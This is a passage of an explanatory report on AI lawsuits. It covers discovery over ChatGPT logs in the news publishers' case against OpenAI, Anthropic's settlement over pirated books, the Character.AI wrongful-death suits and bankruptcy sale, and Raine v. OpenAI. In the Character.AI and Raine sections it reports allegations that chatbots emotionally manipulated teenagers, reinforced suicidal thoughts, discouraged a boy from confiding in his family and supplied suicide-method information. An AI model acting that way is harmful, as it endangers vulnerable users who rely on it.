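The News Plaintiffs dispute that the sample was random. They say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. This could have lowered the measured rate, but only to a limited extent. If the missing conversations had reproduced articles ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 1.9 times the measured one. For the true rate to reach one in 10,000, they would have needed to reproduce articles more than 800 times as often as the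 rest.

Redaction may have been a bigger problem. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* reports that Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and redact less. OpenAI delivered a new version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The plaintiffs say that it still hid some of their names and web addresses. A masked name in the middle of a copied paragraph could prevent an exact match and lower the count.

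### Another 88 million logs

While inspecting OpenAI's material, the plaintiffs had come across a document and a directory of source code for Project Giraffe, OpenAI's work on measuring and preventing the reproduction of copyrighted text. These led them to two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they are better evidence of what the models do without the filter. OpenAI had called the logs unrepresentative and useless to the case. In May it said the larger set had been on the plaintiffs' inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the plaintiffs had spent months fighting for data they could already access, because nobody had told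 them what it was.

The two sides' experts do not seem to have found much more copying in the additional logs. OpenAI counts 68 alleged reproductions in their opening reports, which draw on 108 million conversations, or about 0.6 per million. The plaintiffs may have had too little time to search the later sets fully.

Wang also allowed the plaintiffs to obtain parts of the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the witness it chose to testify on its behalf about its searches. The lawyers' objections and the witness's answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, she wrote in an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows these cases.

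The witness testified again in April. The News Plaintiffs say he admitted that OpenAI had been able to search its logs all along, and that it had assembled the set of 78 million by June 2023, before the Times sued. But OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that building a search system would be slow and expensive.

### The request for sanctions

Wang had put off a decision on sanctions in March. On 9 July the News Plaintiffs filed a new motion, asking the court to:

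- bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million
- find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work
- prohibit OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and tell the jury about the finding
- make OpenAI pay the legal and expert costs of obtaining the evidence

OpenAI called the accusation that it had hidden evidence false, and described the motion as another attempt to get at users' irrelevant conversations.

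The request for costs looks the easiest to justify if the court agrees that OpenAI misdescribed what it could search. A finding of systematic copying would go much further, because it would replace the measured rate with a presumption, although the plaintiffs' own experts found rates close to OpenAI's. To impose that finding over the deleted logs, the court would have to find that OpenAI meant to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence, but it has more freedom if it finds that OpenAI disobeyed an order.

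Wang and Stein have sometimes ruled against the plaintiffs. Wang mostly rejected requests to widen discovery in January 2026, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. In October the court granted OpenAI's motion to strike a study because the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed funding it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. The US Justice Department had backed OpenAI's fair use defence the day before. The plaintiffs are pressing their claims about ChatGPT's outputs only against Microsoft for now, because the same claims against OpenAI depend on the sanctions motion. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not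 ruled by early November.

### Seven million pirated books

Authors in the New York case also allege that OpenAI downloaded books from pirate websites. In November 2025 Wang rejected OpenAI's claim of privilege and ordered its in-house lawyers to share their messages about training datasets the company had deleted, according to Law360. Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a California case after similar evidence emerged there.

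Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. Through discovery they obtained internal messages, testimony and records of the files Anthropic had collected. Judge William Alsup described much of this material in a public ruling on 23 June 2025.

The records showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. At least five million came from Library Genesis (LibGen), at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, and nearly 200,000 from a dataset called Books3. Anthropic kept them in a permanent central library, including books it had decided not to use for training. Alsup wrote that the company could have bought books but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought millions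 of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Alsup ruled separately on each use. He found training to be fair use, calling it "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", a phrase that OpenAI now quotes in its defence. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had bought them and only changed their format. But building a library of pirated copies was not, and he sent that claim to trial. No one can tell from a model's answers whether its developer bought or pirated a book, so without the internal records Alsup would have had little basis for separating the library from the training.

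### From file lists to $1.5 billion

On 17 July Alsup certified a class, allowing the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The class covered the owners of registered books that Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Catalogue data from those two sites made it possible to identify the books and their owners. Alsup left out Books3, whose records were much poorer.

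Once the parties had removed duplicates and ineligible titles, the list came to about 482,460 works. US copyright law allows at least $750 in damages for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The possible total therefore ranged from

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million

to

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

The internal messages were especially dangerous to Anthropic because a jury could have treated them as evidence of wilful infringement. The company asked an appeals court to review the class certification, but settled in September 2025, three months before trial was due to begin.

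Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that this was the largest copyright settlement as of July 2026, but a small fraction of Anthropic's market value, then $965 billion. The settlement is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois law on frontier developers.

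They describe the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated works, but Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training. The remaining claim was about downloading and keeping the books.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. That exception matters because other plaintiffs may need the files as evidence.

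The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or change any model, or to let an outside body inspect its training data in future. The Federal Trade Commission had made Everalbum delete its models as well as its photographs, but the authors had little basis for requesting model deletion after losing their claim over training. Anthropic did not admit liability, and the settlement covers only its past conduct and leaves authors free to sue if Claude reproduces their books.

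### Why the public sees so little of it

The protective order in New York lets the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts use OpenAI's evidence in the lawsuit but not publish it. Redactions in the public filings cover traffic figures, executives' comments and much of what OpenAI's witness said about searching the logs. The news organisations allege copying at five stages, but their public brief doesn't reveal what the fifth is.

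OpenAI chose to disclose that its expert found 24 reproductions. Readers can't examine those conversations or try a different definition of copying, so they must rely on the opposing experts to expose each other's mistakes. This is a better safeguard than a company blog post offers, because both sides have the data and a strong reason to look for errors.

More evidence may become public later, because US courts strongly presume that the public may see documents a judge relies on in deciding a case, though the judge can still protect trade secrets. In the Anthropic case, the public learned about the pirated library mainly because Alsup described it in his opinion. The case then settled before the trial, where witnesses would have had to explain the decisions behind it in open court.

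### What the cases cost, and what they leave out

The Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies by July 2026, including one against Perplexity, an AI search company. Few authors or local newspapers could afford that. A class action spreads the cost, but only if a judge certifies the class and a law firm is willing to take the risk.

The plaintiffs received a usable sample of conversations more than two years after the Times sued. The newest conversations in the sample were from November 2024, so it can't show how OpenAI's current models behave. That hardly matters for a claim about past copying, but it would make the sample a poor basis for deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

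Copyright law also limits what the experts can look for. For example, the protective order doesn't allow the plaintiffs to use the 20 million conversations to study how ChatGPT answers people who mention suicide, although the sample would be large enough. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which suggests at least 10,000 such messages in the sample.

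This also protects the people who wrote those messages. Removing a name doesn't always hide a person who has described their job, town and illness. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited a law review article by Paul Ohm on how often anonymised data can be traced. But OpenAI had kept the conversations in the first place, and Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much.

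A court could reduce the intrusion by appointing a neutral expert to run both sides' searches on OpenAI's machines. The expert could report how many conversations the searches covered and how many matched, and release only the matches and a small random sample of the rest. The plaintiffs would still need a way to check whether the searches missed anything, for example by planting known passages among the logs. They would also need to know which sets of logs existed, and in this case they learned of the 88 million only from a project name in OpenAI's files.

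## The Character.AI lawsuits: liability, settlement and bankruptcy

Families who sue a chatbot company over a child's death often start with the child's conversations with the chatbot, saved on the child's phone or account. The newspapers in New York spent two years trying to get similar evidence. The families lack the company's records of why the chatbot answered as it did and who knew about the danger.

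Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology two months earlier. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), Garcia's main allegation was that an emotionally manipulative chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

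### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Judges developed the rule for things like cars and power tools, and have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book or a film. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. It cited earlier cases in which courts had rejected claims that songs or games led to a suicide.

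Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025, including product liability. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

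That line is easy to draw for an age check but much harder for a character that keeps declaring its love, because the character's words are both the result of training decisions and the content of the conversation. Character Technologies asked for an immediate appeal in June, arguing that the ruling could affect millions of Americans' access to information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The parties settled before an appeals court decided the question.

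### What a family has to prove

Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations could support a claim if they were true. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove a defect, causation and damage.

| What the plaintiff must prove | Evidence a family may have | Evidence the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Defect: the design was unreasonably dangerous, or the warnings were inadequate | The conversations, and tests of the public app | Internal test results, complaints, and safeguards it considered and rejected |
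| Causation: the defect was a substantial cause of the harm | The conversations, medical and school records, and testimony from people who knew the child | Complete logs with times, safety alerts, and the version of the model the child used |
| Damage: the harm and its extent | Medical bills and the family's own loss | Little, except for punitive damages, which depend on what managers knew |

The legal test for a defect varies by state. In California, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that never tested a safeguard would have trouble proving that.

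Causation is usually the hardest element to prove, because a suicide rarely has a single cause. US courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which nobody else was liable, though with exceptions. If the company had kept the same version of the model, an expert could rerun the child's messages on it with and without a safeguard and compare the replies. That would show how the safeguard changed the chatbot's answers, but not whether it would have changed what the child did.

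### A settlement with few public facts

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings disclosed who was settling and that the agreements covered all claims, but not the amounts or other terms. Jones reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October.

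The public knows far more about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors than about the Character.AI settlements because Anthropic's was a class action. A judge must approve a class settlement, and class members who weren't in the negotiations need to know its terms. A settlement with one family normally doesn't need a judge's approval.

Confidentiality can suit a grieving family, which may want compensation without years of litigation or a public trial about a child's private life. But it keeps other parents from learning what the company's internal records showed, and later plaintiffs have to request the same documents again. Florida has a law against court orders and contracts that conceal a "public hazard", including a dangerous product. The law could help a family that wants to speak about a defect, though it is uncertain whether it covers chatbots and how far federal courts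 must apply it.

### What changed for teenagers

Character.AI changed its product several times while the lawsuits were under way.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Messages directing users to a crisis line, reminders of time spent, and stricter filters for minors | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers, and a promise of parental controls | Families in Texas had sued days earlier |
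| November 2025 | No more open-ended chats for under-18s | New lawsuits, letters from state attorneys general, a federal order for information and a new California law |

The first two changes followed lawsuits so closely that the lawsuits probably affected at least the timing of the changes. But Garcia's case also received heavy press coverage, and the company had been working on some of the features before she sued.

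The third change can't be attributed to any one cause. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned 13 technology companies that they would face enforcement action if they failed to protect children, according to Gibson Dunn's *Balancing Support for Federal Frameworks with Enforcement Autonomy* (2025). When Character.AI announced the change in October, it cited press reports and regulators' questions. This is some evidence that regulators influenced the decision, although a company facing several lawsuits has a reason not to say that they prompted a safety measure.

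The change also left minors with other features, including one called Stories. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office said in a complaint that minors could still use Stories to set up scenarios between characters, and alleged that these could be explicit and romantic. Kentucky sued on 8 January 2026, a day after news of the families' settlements. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. The families' settlements could not end Kentucky's case, because the state had its own claims.

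### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Computing alone cost an average of $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, and by August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

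A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, including the exchange of evidence. Injured people can file claims in the bankruptcy or ask the judge to let their lawsuits continue, for example to collect from the company's liability insurance. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, such as Google, and it has an exception for governments enforcing public safety and consumer law. A state can usually continue its case and get a court order requiring the company to change its product, but it has to claim any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

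Injured people rank low among those creditors. Lenders with security over the company's assets come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and certain wages and taxes. Most injury claims share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If $20 million is left and the valid unsecured claims total $100 million, each of these creditors receives 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million award would get $2 million.

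A family that had settled but not yet been paid would be in the same position. Even a family that had been paid might have to return the money, because a bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover payments that an insolvent company made in the 90 days before it filed.

### Twenty-one million accounts for sale

Character.AI's most valuable remaining assets were its app, its models and its users. On 14 November it chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

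The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which would have included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the data also included location details and the internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The proposed contract didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and the buyer could resell the data.

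Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had already set out nine conditions for a sale in October. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the company's draft contract. The states now wanted the judge, Brendan Shannon, to reject the terms or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they also accused the company of giving bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court, the states or users. If so, bidders could learn more about the product's dangers than the regulators investigating it.

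Bankruptcy law gives customers extra protection if a company promised not to transfer their data. Character.AI's privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but Bot Mutiny argues that the policy made no such promise. On 18 November, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog appointed an independent privacy ombudsman, who can advise the judge on the sale but can't block it.

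Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the bid was worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The cash from both deals would cover a little over five months of losses at the August rate.

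The company also announced that the buyer would not receive under-18 accounts or their associated data. The announcement came within two weeks of the states' objection and met one of their central demands, so their pressure is the most likely explanation. Adults' chats would still transfer so that those users could keep their accounts. Both sales need Shannon's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

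Excluding the accounts doesn't remove what the models may have learned from them. The states asked Shannon to also exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the Federal Trade Commission's order against Everalbum and a similar 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. Jones wants the sale of the models paused until the sources of their training data have been checked. Such a check may be feasible, because the company told the bidder it had kept records of the sources and consents. A pause would reduce the amount creditors receive.

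### Liability and evidence after a sale

According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. People the old company injured would then have a claim on the sale proceeds and generally couldn't sue the buyer. The buyer would be responsible for what its chatbots do after the sale. Without this protection, bidders would offer less, or nothing, for a company with unknown liabilities, and creditors would be worse off.

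The rule has limits. General Motors sold its main business in bankruptcy in 2009 without telling customers about an ignition switch that some of its staff knew was faulty. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale couldn't block claims from owners who had received no proper notice. That decision doesn't bind the court in Delaware, but it gives future plaintiffs an argument if Character.AI knew of dangers it didn't disclose.

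Bankruptcy can make evidence harder to obtain even if nobody destroys any records. The company must still preserve its records during the bankruptcy, but it will soon have little money to search them and few employees who can explain them. Bot Mutiny reports that the only employee the proposed contract required the buyer to hire was the company's top lawyer. If the records move to the buyer, a plaintiff may have to subpoena a business that wasn't involved in the original decisions.

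Deleting children's chats would protect their privacy but destroy evidence for any child who has not yet sued, and minors often have until some time after they turn 18 to sue. Shannon could have an independent custodian keep an encrypted copy that only the user, the family or a court could open.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found thousands of pages of his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They say that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened.

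The chats show what ChatGPT told Adam but not why. In an amended complaint that October, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had weakened its instructions to the model about self-harm and cut short the safety tests of GPT-4o to release it before a rival product. To prove this, they need earlier drafts of the instructions, test schedules and the messages of the staff who approved the changes. Besides damages, they want OpenAI to check users' ages, automatically end conversations about self-harm, and undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The audits would give the monitor continuing access, which Garcia's settlement isn't known to provide.

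OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said his full chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. It accused the family of quoting his chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and prohibit users from bypassing its safeguards.

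The argument about his earlier history is serious, because the Raines have to show that ChatGPT made a substantial difference. The terms of use are a weaker defence, because a company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore them. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they show that a safeguard often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and continued the conversation.

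OpenAI's answer moved the case towards the exchange of evidence and a possible trial. That exchange can be painful for families too. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and a month later it introduced parental controls.

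### Does liability prevent harm?

The timing of the changes at both companies suggests that lawsuits can influence a product long before a verdict. A lawsuit also gives a company a financial reason to prevent harms that its regulator hasn't thought of. But this incentive is weaker than the size of the harm would suggest.

One reason is the standard of proof. A plaintiff in a civil case must normally show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is statistical, and users suffer a certain harm R times as often as similar people who don't use the product, the chance that the product caused any one user's case is roughly

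(R − 1) / R

Suppose 100 users would have suffered the harm anyway and the product adds 20 cases. R is then 1.2, and the chance that the product caused any one of the 120 people's harm is about 17%. None of them could win on the statistics alone, so the company might pay nothing for 20 real injuries. Users' conversations can help identify some of the 20, which makes chatbots easier to sue over than many chemicals. Conversations are less useful for gradual harms, such as a small increase in loneliness among millions of users, where victims may not know they were harmed. A state can sue over a deceptive or unfair practice without identifying a victim, so cases like Kentucky's are better suited to this kind of harm.

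Settlements also weaken deterrence. The company still pays, and its own lawyers learn how costly the design was, but competitors don't learn which design choice was dangerous or what it cost. An early settlement may still be the best result for the family, and it would be unfair to expect a bereaved parent to refuse one for the sake of a precedent.

Insolvency limits what a company can lose. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a 50% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The safeguard is worth buying, because the expected harm is $50 million. But a company with only $30 million in assets has an expected loss of just $15 million, so it would save money on average by skipping the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the "judgment-proof problem". The problem is worse for an AI catastrophe, which could cost more than even the largest developer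 owns.

A solvent partner can help, as when Google joined the settlement with the families, although it denied responsibility for Character.AI's product. A legislature could also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge more for dangerous designs. But insurers have little experience on which to base their prices, and in late 2025 several large ones asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.
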